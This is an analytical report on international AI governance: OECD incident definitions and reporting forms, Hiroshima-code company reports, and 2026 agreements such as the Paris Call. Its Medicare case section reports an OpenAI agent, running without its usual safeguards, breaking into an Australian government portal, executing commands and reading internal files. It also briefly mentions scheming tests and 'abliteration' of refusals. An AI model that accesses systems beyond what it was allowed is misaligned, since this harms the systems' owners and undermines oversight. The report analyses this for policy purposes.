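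The Act moves autonomy and adaptiveness into the OECD's definition, describing an AI system as one "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The phrase about autonomy comes from the OECD's 2019 text, which the OECD had already reworded. The OECD's sentence on autonomy only describes how systems vary, but under the Act a company can argue that its product has no autonomy and so falls outside the law. The Act's preamble also excludes systems that only follow rules written by people, so the maker of a conventional tax calculator has a good case for exemption.

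The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, adopted the OECD's definition of an AI system almost word for word in its 2024 convention on AI. California's SB 53 uses a shorter version that omits the list of outputs and the reference to adaptation. These differences are small, and a chatbot is an AI system under all of the texts. The definition spread easily partly because it imposes no obligations, so legislatures can adopt it while disagreeing about what duties developers have to the public.

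### What counts as an incident

The OECD's work on AI incidents is closer to a technical standard than its principles are. It started with a concept note in November 2022 and an expert group in January 2023. According to *Name it to tame it*, an article on the OECD's AI site, the definitions alone took more than 18 months of deliberation. The drafters compared over 30 existing frameworks, standards and laws.

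The result distinguishes harm that has happened from harm that could happen. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define an AI incident as an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to one of four kinds of harm:

- injury or damage to people's health, including their mental health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
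- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An AI hazard is an event that "could plausibly lead to" one of these harms, so a near miss counts as a hazard. If a hospital's AI system recommends a fatal dose, the event is an incident if a nurse gives the dose and a hazard if the nurse notices the mistake in time.

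Each category has a more severe version. A serious incident involves, for example, a death or a "serious and irreversible" disruption of infrastructure, and a disaster is a serious incident that may exceed a community's capacity to cope. Perset and Aranda aligned the definition of a serious incident with the one then proposed for the EU AI Act, so in this case the OECD borrowed from the EU. They also accept that each jurisdiction may define seriousness differently. This made agreement easier, but two countries can use the same form and still produce statistics that don't match.

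### The reporting form and the monitor

In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) next developed the form from four sources: the OECD's scheme for classifying AI systems, its portal on product recalls, its incidents monitor, and the AI Incidents Database, which a non-profit project runs. Together these contained 88 possible criteria. They kept the ten that appeared in at least three of the sources and added 19 to fill gaps, for a total of 29.

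Only seven of the 29 fields are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's connection to the incident, information about the person submitting the report, supporting material, severity, and type of harm. The date, the country, and the names of the system and its developer are optional. This makes sense for a form anyone can use, since a member of the public hurt by a chatbot's advice may not know which company built the model, but it makes less sense for a developer reporting on itself. Perset and colleagues allow for this by letting national authorities make more fields mandatory.

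The framework is a data format and leaves most of a reporting system undecided. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) identifies seven choices in designing one: its goal, who reports and to whom, which types of incident count, whether near misses count, how to enforce reporting, whether reporters can stay anonymous, and what happens after a report. The OECD has covered types of incident and near misses in detail. It has set no deadline for reports, named no authority to receive them and set no penalty for failing to report, because it left those matters to national law.

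For now, the OECD's own data come from the press. Its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor scans reputable news outlets, which it selects by web traffic, and classifies the events they report. This method is cheap, works worldwide and doesn't require companies to co-operate. In their 2025 paper, Perset and colleagues planned to also let people submit reports directly, partly to make the data more representative.

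Because the monitor relies on press reports, it misses incidents journalists don't know about, such as a near miss inside a laboratory that nobody leaks and the developer doesn't announce. It probably also misses events that only small or local outlets cover. A rise in the count may reflect more harm or only more interest from editors. The monitor's severity scale, as the 2025 paper describes it, mostly concerns physical harm, so it doesn't work well for a break-in where nobody gets hurt.

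### The Medicare case

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a web portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending as part of an internal evaluation. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then got the Medicare portal's server to carry out its instructions, then read parts of internal program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information.

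OpenAI did not notice the breach until it reviewed past agent activity, a review begun partly because of July's attack on Hugging Face. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) dates the discovery to 11 August, and the tabled documents show that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff read the email the next afternoon and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The public learned of the breach around 24 September, so a monitor that relies on news reports could not have recorded it until about fourteen weeks after it happened.

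The next table applies the OECD's form to the case. It assumes that OpenAI's record of 12 August contained the basic facts, which is likely but not certain.

| Field | Mandatory? | When someone could have completed it |
|---|---|---|
| Title, description, connection to the AI system | Yes | OpenAI on 12 August; Services Australia on 11 September, from the email |
| Information about the submitter | Yes | On the day of any report |
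| Supporting material | Yes | OpenAI on 12 August, from its records |
| Severity and type of harm | Yes | A provisional answer on 12 August; a firm one after the investigation |
| Date and country | No | OpenAI on 12 August |
| System's name, version and level of autonomy | No | OpenAI on 12 August; nobody else without its help |
| Amount of harm | No | After the forensic investigation, which was still running in late September |
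| Steps to reproduce the incident | No | OpenAI on 12 August, but unsafe to publish before the agency had fixed the flaw |
| Action taken | No | Services Australia from 14 September, when it began its repairs |

OpenAI could therefore have completed every mandatory field, some provisionally, about four weeks before it wrote to Australia. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), the company says it waited because it wanted to finish its investigation and give the agencies a detailed account. It now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The form would have suited a short first notice followed by a fuller report, but the OECD did not divide it into stages.

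Severity is the hardest field to fill in. Nobody was injured, the portal kept working and the data were not personal. The strongest argument for calling the breach an incident is that it harmed property, which for the OECD includes financial and reputational damage to organisations. If that argument fails, the breach is a hazard, because an agent that can run commands on a government server could plausibly have done much worse. It was almost certainly not a serious incident, so a law that required reports only of serious incidents would probably not have covered it.

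A reporting deadline would have shortened part of the delay. Of the 84 days between the breach and the email, about 55 passed before OpenAI recorded the problem and 29 afterwards. Deadlines normally run from discovery. A 72-hour limit, which EU data protection law sets for telling regulators about breaches of personal data, would have required OpenAI to report by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. A 15-day limit, which SB 53 sets for the incidents it covers, would have made the deadline 27 August. Neither limit would have shortened the first 55 days, and a company that looks less carefully for problems also gets a later deadline because it discovers them later. A duty to monitor agents while they run would have been more useful for those first 55 days.

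In practice, earlier notice would have shortened the time that a government server had an open flaw. Services Australia confirmed the flaw within five days of the email, so if it had been told in mid-August, it might have fixed the flaw before the end of that month. No public evidence shows that anyone else used it in the meantime, and the damage from late notice in this case may have been mostly political.

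Australia was also responsible for part of the delay. The email sat unread for almost 36 hours until a daily check of the inbox, and the news took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office, the country's AI Safety Institute and its cyber security co-ordinator. A reporting deadline is much less useful if the law doesn't also specify who must receive the report and ensure that someone is checking for it.

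On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the case. One is that the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) is therefore right that no reporting duty exists yet or has a start date, although CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reports that Australia will require companies to report immediately when their models go rogue. The government intends to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. OpenAI is unlikely to object to a reporting requirement in it, since its chief strategy officer told a parliamentary inquiry that the company would support mandatory reporting of similar incidents,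 according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026).

The recommendation covers "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents" and does not require any harm, so it would include the Medicare breach regardless of how the severity field was filled in. But it might cover too much. OpenAI's review covered billions of agent runs, and a regulator would learn very little from receiving a report on every run in which an agent disobeyed. A workable rule might require a prompt report whenever an agent enters an outside organisation's system without permission, and let laboratories report internal near misses voluntarily.

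### Preparing for what nobody can predict

*How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, a post published on the OECD's site on 4 December 2026, takes a different approach to such cases. It separates risk from uncertainty. Officials usually assess a risk by estimating how likely an event is and how much damage it would do. Under uncertainty, they can't estimate one or both with any confidence. The post's example is cyber crime, where experts know that advanced AI can help with some attacks but not how much more frequent or severe attacks will become across an economy.

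The paper draws on a guide for policymakers that three researchers wrote with the support of Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. The paper suggests that governments spend less effort on predicting events and more on reducing vulnerabilities, limiting how far harm can spread, and keeping the ability to change course. It argues that governments can't wait, because AI use is growing quickly. The share of firms in OECD countries that use AI rose from 8.7% in 2023 to 20.2% in 2025.

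In the Medicare case, this would have meant a better-protected portal and a staffed contact point, and both would have helped however likely a rogue agent was. But the approach puts much of the work on the possible victims, and a statistics agency can't be expected to defend itself against every experimental model in the world. The post expresses its authors' views and is not an OECD standard. Turning it into a Recommendation would require the whole procedure from the expert group onwards.

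### Wording, membership and sanctions

The need for consensus partly explains the Recommendation's qualifiers. Mechanisms for overriding a system should exist "as appropriate", and mechanisms for protecting the integrity of information only "where technically feasible". Many officials also prefer flexible rules even when they are free to write strict ones. *Notebook From Paris* (Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, 2026), a lawyer's first-hand account of an OECD forum on consumer policy in December 2026, reports that panellists from the EU, Indonesia, Germany, Argentina and Spain favoured principles that could adapt to new technology. One of them added that new consumer rights "are worth little if they cannot be enforced".

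The OECD's membership limits the reach of its standards more. China, a non-member with several leading AI developers, is not listed among the countries that have adhered to the Recommendation. In June 2019 it joined the other G20 leaders in welcoming AI principles drawn from the OECD's text. That gave the original principles some standing with the Chinese government, but the OECD didn't add the paragraph on overriding and decommissioning AI systems until five years later. The incident framework has somewhat wider support because the OECD approved it through the Global Partnership on AI, which includes some non-members. Indian officials contributed to the framework.

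A country that ignores the Recommendation also faces no sanction. Australia, as an OECD member, has been an adherent since 2019. When OpenAI's email arrived seven years later, Australia still had no rule requiring an AI developer to report a breach of this kind.

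## How companies report under the Hiroshima code of conduct

AI developers can already report their safety practices to the OECD, though no law requires them to. The OECD runs a public questionnaire, called the reporting framework, in which organisations describe how they apply the G7's Hiroshima code. Twenty-five organisations published a report in 2025, and the OECD received 31 reports, submitted on a revised form, between June and September 2026. The OECD publishes the answers in full and does not check whether they are true.

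### From eleven actions to 39 questions

The G7's leaders began the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) at their summit in May 2023, when chatbots and image generators were spreading quickly. They had a code by October. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study by two American research organisations, the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, reports that the G7's digital ministers adopted the code in December as part of a wider policy package.

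The code sets out eleven actions. Developers should assess and reduce risks before release, watch for misuse and incidents afterwards, and publish what their systems can and cannot do. They should also share information about incidents, disclose their risk policies, secure their models and help people recognise AI-generated content. The last four actions concern safety research, work on global problems such as climate change, technical standards, and the protection of personal data and intellectual property.

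At first, outsiders had no organised way to learn who was following the code. G7 ministers committed in March 2024 to monitoring it and asked the OECD for a method, as Italy's G7 presidency explains in *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The OECD wrote a questionnaire and tested it for seven weeks that summer with 20 organisations in ten countries, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued report on the pilot phase of the application of Hiroshima Process*. The reporting framework launched on 7 February 2025, according to *Reporting Framework* by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. By then, 13 companies had pledged to report, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the OECD gave them until 15 April.

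The G7 wrote the code in about five months. The first reports took almost eighteen more months, about twice as long as California's legislature took to pass SB 53.

The original questionnaire has 39 questions in seven sections.

| Section | Questions | An example of what the OECD asks |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification and evaluation | 8 | How the organisation tests whether a system is fit to leave development |
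| Risk management and information security | 8 | How it protects unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model |
| Transparency reporting | 5 | Whether it publishes the results of its safety evaluations |
| Governance and incident management | 8 | Whether it reports incidents publicly |
| Content authentication and provenance | 2 | How users can tell that they are dealing with an AI system |
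| Research and investment | 4 | Which research it supports on security, bias and other risks |
| Human and global interests | 4 | Whether it supports digital training for the public |

The sections do not match the code's actions one for one. According to the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, the first section covers four actions: risk assessment, information sharing, security and technical standards. The questions cover what an organisation does but set no minimum standard, so a company can complete the form by accurately describing a weak practice.

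### Filing a report

In the first round, an organisation could report if it was based in an OECD country, a member country of the Global Partnership on AI or a jurisdiction that adheres to the OECD's AI Recommendation. This appears to exclude developers in China. The G7 has also gathered 57 countries into a "Friends Group" that supports the Hiroshima process, but Bogen and colleagues point out that organisations from 13 of them, including Indonesia, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates, were ineligible or, in a few cases, could not be sure they were eligible.

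The organisation attests that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge. Under the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff then confirm that the organisation comes from an eligible jurisdiction, has answered every question and has provided working links. They "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions". The OECD can request supporting information, which it doesn't publish, but the procedure includes no audit, so in practice nobody verifies the answers.

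Organisations must renew their reports at least every twelve months. The OECD may ask for extra information between reports, and a serious incident would be an obvious reason to do so. The OECD can remove an organisation from its public list for missing a renewal, ignoring a request, giving untrue information or acting against its own report. OECD staff don't check the answers, so they would probably learn of a false one only from a journalist, a regulator or a former employee.

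Removal is a mild penalty. *OECD Launches Voluntary Reporting Framework on AI Risk Management Practices* (2025), a post on the legal blog Inside Global Tech, notes that a listed company gets its name and logo on an OECD web page, but that the listing neither endorses the company nor certifies that it complies with the code.

### One question, two answers

One question in the first section is about how a company decides that a model is ready to leave development. It mentions red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model cause harm or misbehave. OpenAI and Anthropic both answered it in reports dated 15 April 2025 on the OECD's site, the day of the deadline.

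In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), OpenAI says it uses both people and automated tools to attack its models. Before launching GPT-4o, it worked with more than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages and had access to versions of the model over several months. It also names the American and British government institutes, METR and Apollo as outside evaluators. Apollo had tested OpenAI's o1 model for scheming, the covert pursuit of aims its developers did not intend.

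In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), Anthropic answers with a single sentence that refers the reader to a section of the Transparency Hub on its website. It answers most of the other questions the same way. The linked material is more substantial. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* describes tests for deception and for misuse such as fraud, and names METR and the two government institutes as outside evaluators. But the page now calls the American institute by a name the institute adopted only in June 2025, so Anthropic must have edited the page after submitting its report in April 2025, and the link no longer leads to the text as submitted.

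Both companies report that they attack their own models before release and let some of the same outsiders test them. That is useful to a business choosing a supplier, or to a smaller developer wondering what is normal. But the reports don't show which company tests more thoroughly. OpenAI gives the number of testers for one model, which was already eleven months old when the company filed, and Anthropic's answer contains no comparable number. Neither answer includes a test result or any information on whether a finding ever delayed a release. Elsewhere in its report, OpenAI explains that a model rated "High" for dangerous capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one rated "Critical" needs them before further development, but it doesn't say which tests or scores lead to either rating.

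The question about risk metrics has a similar outcome. OpenAI lists the kinds of metrics it uses, such as how often a model's outputs trigger a flag, and warns that risk scores may need rechecking as a system changes. It gives no values, and Anthropic again refers to its website. Both companies answered "yes" when the OECD asked if they use incident reports to identify risks, which makes their answers easy to compare but doesn't show any difference between them.

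A company's answer can be too general to show which systems a safeguard covers. In its 2025 report, OpenAI wrote that for advanced agents it ran real-time evaluations that "track and enforce safe behavior". The Medicare breach happened fourteen months later, and the company took about 55 days to record it. The 2025 answer may still have been true, since OpenAI may have meant only the agents its customers use and not those in internal evaluations, but the report didn't make clear which agents were monitored.

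### The first round of reports

In September 2025, Perset and Fialho Esposito analysed the first 20 reports in *How are AI developers managing risks?*, a paper for the OECD. They compared the written answers across the seven themes and called the results preliminary. The respondents included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as telecommunications companies, advisers, and research and educational institutions.

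Many organisations described increasingly sophisticated ways of finding and reducing risks, including adversarial testing and the use of AI tools to study how models behave. Large technology firms tended to have more advanced practices, especially for risks to society as a whole. Smaller developers concentrated on specific risks and often informed clients directly through contracts, according to MLex's *Larger AI developers have more advanced risk assessments, OECD says* (2025). Apart from some large firms, few organisations used watermarks or other technical means to mark AI-generated content.

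When the OECD announced these findings, it said that leading developers "are taking significant steps to make their systems more robust and secure". A comparison of self-written answers cannot establish that. The analysis shows which practices companies report, and its results would be much the same if some of those practices worked badly. The contrast between large and small firms has the same weakness, since a large firm has more staff both to write policies and to test models.

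Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, reported that the answers also varied a great deal, partly because the form had so little structure. Bogen and colleagues examined 24 reports available by late November. Eighteen came from large enterprises, and Japan and the United States together accounted for 16. The reports ranged from nine to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten combined these with details of particular models, and one concentrated on its models. Comparing two reports may therefore mean comparing one company's general practices with another's models.

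Bogen and colleagues suggest that companies under heavy public scrutiny, which have the most to report, may give less detail in the form than they could and direct readers to documents they already control. Companies also rarely supplied numbers such as error rates, and most did not separate what they were already doing from what they planned to do.

Brookings receives unrestricted donations from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and one of the study's co-authors had moved to Amazon Web Services by the time it was published. The study is mostly favorable to the reporting framework. Its criticisms of large developers are probably more credible because they run against the interests of Brookings' donors.

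### The shorter form of May 2026

The OECD launched version 2.0 of the reporting framework in Paris on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. It wanted more participants, particularly small and medium-sized firms. *Hiroshima AI cherche encore ses locuteurs pour devenir un standard mondial*, an article in the French business publication Alliancy, described 25 reports in a year as a modest total for a project backed by the G7.

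The new form has separate questions for organisations that develop models, those that build applications on them, and those that use AI systems in their own work (deployers). Several questions now combine tick-boxes with written explanations, so the OECD can count how many organisations report a practice and also read how each one carries it out. The OECD also added questions about AI agents.

More than 50 organisations had pledged to use the new form by the launch, according to the OECD (2026). The list includes Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, as well as the operator of the Paris metro and a preparatory school, but not Anthropic, Meta or xAI. Organisations can report without having pledged, so a company that isn't on the list may still take part. Anthropic did report in 2025, but Meta and xAI were also missing from the pledges of February 2025.

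By the end of September the OECD had 31 reports. Even if all of them came from organisations that had pledged, at least 20 or so of those organisations had not yet filed. The OECD originally asked for reports by 1 September for its next full analysis, but the cut-off is now 15 January 2027.

The OECD's *Inside AI risk management*, published on 23 November 2026, is the first of a series of posts on the 31 reports. A second, the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, followed on 1 December. Both express their authors' views and not the OECD's official position. The figures on agents show what the tick-boxes have made possible:

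| What organisations reported | Number |
|---|---|
| Submitted a report between June and September 2026 | 31 |
| Build or deploy AI agents | 26 |
| Have specific practices for identifying risks from agents | 20 of the 26 |
| Describe how they manage agents' risks over the system's lifecycle | 16 of the 26 |
| Assess the whole system, including the agent's tools and connections | 8 of the 26 |

The last row matters most after the events of 2026. How dangerous an agent is depends heavily on what it can access, and a model that is harmless in a chat window may do damage when it has a web browser and permission to run code. Only eight organisations described an assessment that takes this into account. One of them, a business with fewer than ten employees, checks what each AI tool "could do without human action". The true number could be higher, because the other 18 may do something similar without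 having reported it, or lower, if some organisations did not answer honestly.

### What a company gains or risks by reporting

Supporters expect the framework to make companies' practices easier to compare, let a company write one report instead of several, and put some pressure on developers to keep up with their peers. Paula Goldman, who leads Salesforce's work on the ethical use of AI, stresses the benefit of a single report in *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*, a July 2026 post on the OECD's site. She considers the patchwork of national rules the main obstacle to responsible adoption of AI and wants a common framework and language. She writes as a participant, since Salesforce was among the first companies to report and contributed to version 2.0, and the company has a commercial interest in fewer and more uniform rules.

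Her concern about duplication is still reasonable. A company that sells in Europe, Japan and the United States may have to describe the same tests several times in different formats. The Hiroshima report adds to this work until regulators accept it for their own purposes, and the OECD cannot make them do so.

The best-supported benefit of reporting so far is internal. Participants told the OECD that reporting helped them build expertise and co-ordinate between departments, and Bogen and colleagues add that it can help a company find gaps and clarify who is responsible for what. This seems plausible, since someone preparing a report has to ask the security, legal and research teams what they actually do. Reporting probably helps a company with immature procedures more than it helps OpenAI or Google.

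Pressure from reputation is harder to find. It requires readers who can tell a good report from a poor one, and the first round of reports made that difficult. When Bogen and colleagues surveyed people who work on AI, about half of the 110 respondents had heard of the framework but did not know it in detail. The researchers recruited respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so awareness among AI users in general may well be lower. A public ranking would increase the pressure, but when researchers at the University of Tokyo proposed scoring the reports, they met objections. Companies have an obvious reason to resist a score that might rank them below a competitor.

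The OECD has begun to reduce selective answers by asking better questions. A more serious problem is that some developers don't report at all. The OECD can delist a company that reports and then breaks its commitments, but it has no such penalty for a company that never reports. A cautious lawyer might advise against taking part, because a detailed public statement gives critics something to check. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations that helped to develop the questionnaire submitted a report in the first round. Bogen and colleagues suggest that governments and large customers could count a good report in a company's favour when they award contracts, which would put companies that don't report at a disadvantage.

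### Small firms and frontier risks

A form short enough for a ten-person company could easily be too shallow for a developer of frontier models. To avoid this, Bogen and colleagues proposed a separate, lighter form for organisations with few resources, which would let the OECD keep its expectations of everybody else. The OECD chose a single framework with different questions for different roles. In principle this allows equally detailed reporting, because the OECD can ask developers about the security of model weights without also asking schools.

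The original answers also had less depth to lose than the objection assumes. Frontier developers could write as much as they liked about dangerous capabilities, but one leading company gave a long description without test results and another gave a set of links. Tick-boxes might get more information from them, because a company that must either tick a box for a specific practice or leave it blank can't so easily answer with a general statement.

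Information is more likely to be lost in how the OECD presents the answers. A figure such as 20 out of 26 gives a small software firm the same weight as OpenAI, though a gap at a frontier developer could affect millions of people. It also doesn't show whether the six organisations that reported no specific practices for agents include a frontier developer. The OECD publishes every report in full, so readers can check, but few will read 31 reports. In its next full analysis, the OECD could fix much of this by presenting frontier developers' answers separately and asking those companies for their test results.

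## What governments have agreed with each other and with AI companies

Between September and November 2026, governments announced four international arrangements on advanced AI. Two of them, a declaration released by Finland's president and the Paris Call, deal with testing models and reporting incidents. Neither the United States nor China signed either. In the third, the United States agreed to talk to China about AI incidents. The United States also signed the fourth, which protects the supply chains that AI depends on. None of the four creates a body that could give orders to AI developers.

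The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, hosted the first governmental summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. At the second, in Seoul in 2024, leading developers made their own safety commitments. Both meetings produced broad agreement on addressing risks but no binding rules, according to *World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation*. The third, in Paris in February 2025, focused less on safety and invited a wider range of guests, according to RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*. About 60 countries, including China and India, signed its statement, but the United States and the United Kingdom declined. A British spokesperson said that the UK would "only ever sign up to initiatives that are in UK national interests", as quoted in eWeek's *US and UK Decline ‘Inclusive and Sustainable’ Paris AI Summit Declaration*. The American vice president, JD Vance, warned that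 too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry", according to BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. The next summit in the series was the AI Impact Summit in India in early 2026.

### Two proposals at Évian

G7 leaders met AI executives at a working lunch in Évian, France, on 17 June 2026. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told them that companies alone should not shape AI's future and asked for an international forum. According to AP, he said the forum would establish "globally accepted standards for testing", analyse capabilities and risks impartially, and give nations a place to cooperate.

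Much of what Altman requested already exists, spread across separate organisations. Government institutes test models, a United Nations panel analyses the risks, and the OECD brings countries together. But none of them can make other countries accept its tests, so that part of his request would be new.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led coalition that would shape international rules and standards, according to two unnamed people who spoke to CNBC (Constantin, 2026). *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* also reports that Canada supported the idea. A coalition would need fewer countries to agree than a worldwide forum, and most leading developers are American companies.

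The timing was poor, though, because five days earlier the US government, which would have led the coalition, had issued its directive cutting foreign users off from Anthropic's newest models. French President Emmanuel Macron urged the Americans not to keep cutting-edge AI to themselves, and said France would invest more in its own AI industry in case cooperation broke down.

The lunch produced no binding commitments. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, told AP that participants had discussed several proposals and that the consensus was "we need something".

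### September at the United Nations

On 21 September, as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly, the office of Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, released a declaration with 22 initial signatories. They included Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, the United Arab Emirates and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. The signatories called on companies to adopt transparent safety procedures, including mandatory tests before release, and urged governments to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents.

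The most ambitious idea in the declaration is an international institution that would set standards, make it possible to verify compliance, and call governments together when models cross capability thresholds. The signatories proposed exploring such an institution but did not commit to creating one.

Setting standards would be its easiest job, since the OECD and ISO already do this. Verification would require inspectors with access to developers' models and records, and most leading developers are based in the United States or China, which did not sign. Governments would have to agree on a threshold before it could trigger a meeting, and the EU has struggled to keep even its compute threshold up to date. Governments could start less formally by meeting whenever a developer reports that a model has reached the highest danger level in the developer's own safety framework.

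Two days later, Altman and Amodei both spoke at a UN Security Council meeting on AI. The Council's decisions can bind every UN member, but the United States and China each have a veto, so it cannot impose rules on either country's developers against that government's wishes. The Paris Call later cited the meeting as part of its groundwork but mentioned no decision from it.

The UN's Global Dialogue is also open to countries that smaller AI meetings leave out. Its first session, in Geneva on 6–7 July, was the first international AI forum to include all 193 member states, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. The second session is in May 2027. With ten months between sessions, the forum is better suited to discussing principles than to dealing with incidents.

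### The US–China channel

The United States and China announced their own arrangement at the end of the same week, after President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which nearly match. Both describe a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due no later than November. The White House text uses "super intelligence", President Donald Trump's preferred name for AI in general, while the Chinese text uses "AI".

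The channel is meant to stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who points out that if one country's AI agent got into the other's sensitive infrastructure, it is unclear how the first government would convince the second that it had not ordered the intrusion. When an OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare portal, the victim was an American ally and OpenAI eventually explained what had happened, but a similar break-in between rivals could look like espionage.

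Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that before setting up such a channel, both governments would have to require major AI companies to report serious incidents to them. They would then need to agree on when an incident is serious enough to tell the other side, and probably assign technical staff to the work. California's SB 53 already requires some reports, but its usual 15-day deadline is too long for a crisis.

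The two governments would also need a shared definition of an incident. They could borrow the OECD's, but it is based on harm, and a crisis channel would also have to cover seemingly hostile intrusions whose damage is not yet known.

The channel was still not operating in mid-November. Communication relied largely on direct contact between senior officials, according to Reuters reporting cited in VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

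Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, at a summit of Asian and Pacific economies. Xi called for closer coordination to keep AI under human control. Trump told the summit that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. The next day, he announced that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would be or when the governments would negotiate them.

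The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). That would be a worthwhile norm, but it does not cover how civilian developers test or release models.

Trump's two statements can be reconciled, because a bilateral understanding leaves each government in charge of its own companies and an international regulator would not. Even so, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". The US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips three days before the leaders met.

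### The Paris Call, clause by clause

Macron brought together about 50 people on 9 November 2026, in Paris and by video, to discuss the risks of frontier models. The meeting produced the Paris Call, which the French presidency described as the first declaration to combine company commitments of this kind in support of a coordinated international response, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). Developers had already made commitments in Seoul, but it is newer for heads of government and chief executives to sign the same text.

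The text has three main commitments. The first is that governments, researchers and developers will establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The framework will focus on loss of control and on dangerous misuse, including cyber attacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The signatories expect existing networks such as NAAIMES, which links governments' testing institutes, to help make test methods comparable.

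They also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. This could fix a weakness of the Hiroshima reports, in which OpenAI and Anthropic described their testing without giving results. But the text does not specify who decides which findings are sensitive, and a developer will often have a plausible security reason to withhold the most alarming ones.

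The second commitment assigns responsibility by role, with separate duties for governments and developers. The third covers information sharing and early warning among governments, among companies, and between the two groups. In the version published by the Government of the Netherlands, some of the promises under these headings are much firmer than others.

| Subject | What the signatories promise | How firm the wording is |
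|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Developers will disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks | Firm, but with no deadline or named recipient |
| Shutdown | Developers will have mechanisms to restrict, pause or shut down models, including during training and internal use | Firm for operations "within their control" |
| Outside testing | Developers will support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators | Conditional: "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
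| Whistleblowers | Governments will offer secure, confidential channels and protection from retaliation | Firm |
| Liability | Governments "recognize the need" for laws that clarify who answers for large-scale damage | An acknowledgement, with no promise to legislate |
| Incident mechanism | Signatories see value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help" | Agreement that the question is worth studying |

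The shutdown promise is the most useful of these because it covers training and internal use, including evaluations like the one that led to the Medicare breach. But a developer has to notice a problem before it can stop the model, and it can't shut down copies that other people have downloaded.

Developers acknowledge the danger that people will remove the safeguards from those copies, including by "abliteration", which alters a model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. They don't promise any particular countermeasure. Hugging Face and Mistral AI, which both depend partly on openly available models, might not have signed anything stronger.

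The clause on outside testing has a second qualification. Developers will support such testing "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company that lets outsiders see very little today could claim to be keeping its promise. Some flexibility is legitimate, since an evaluator may be unqualified or may need access that would expose a model to theft, but the clause could have named those cases.

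One of the strongest-sounding promises may require very little in some countries. The signatories commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have established or recognised. The EU AI Act applies in France, Finland and the Netherlands, but developers have no standards to comply with in countries whose authorities have neither established nor recognised any.

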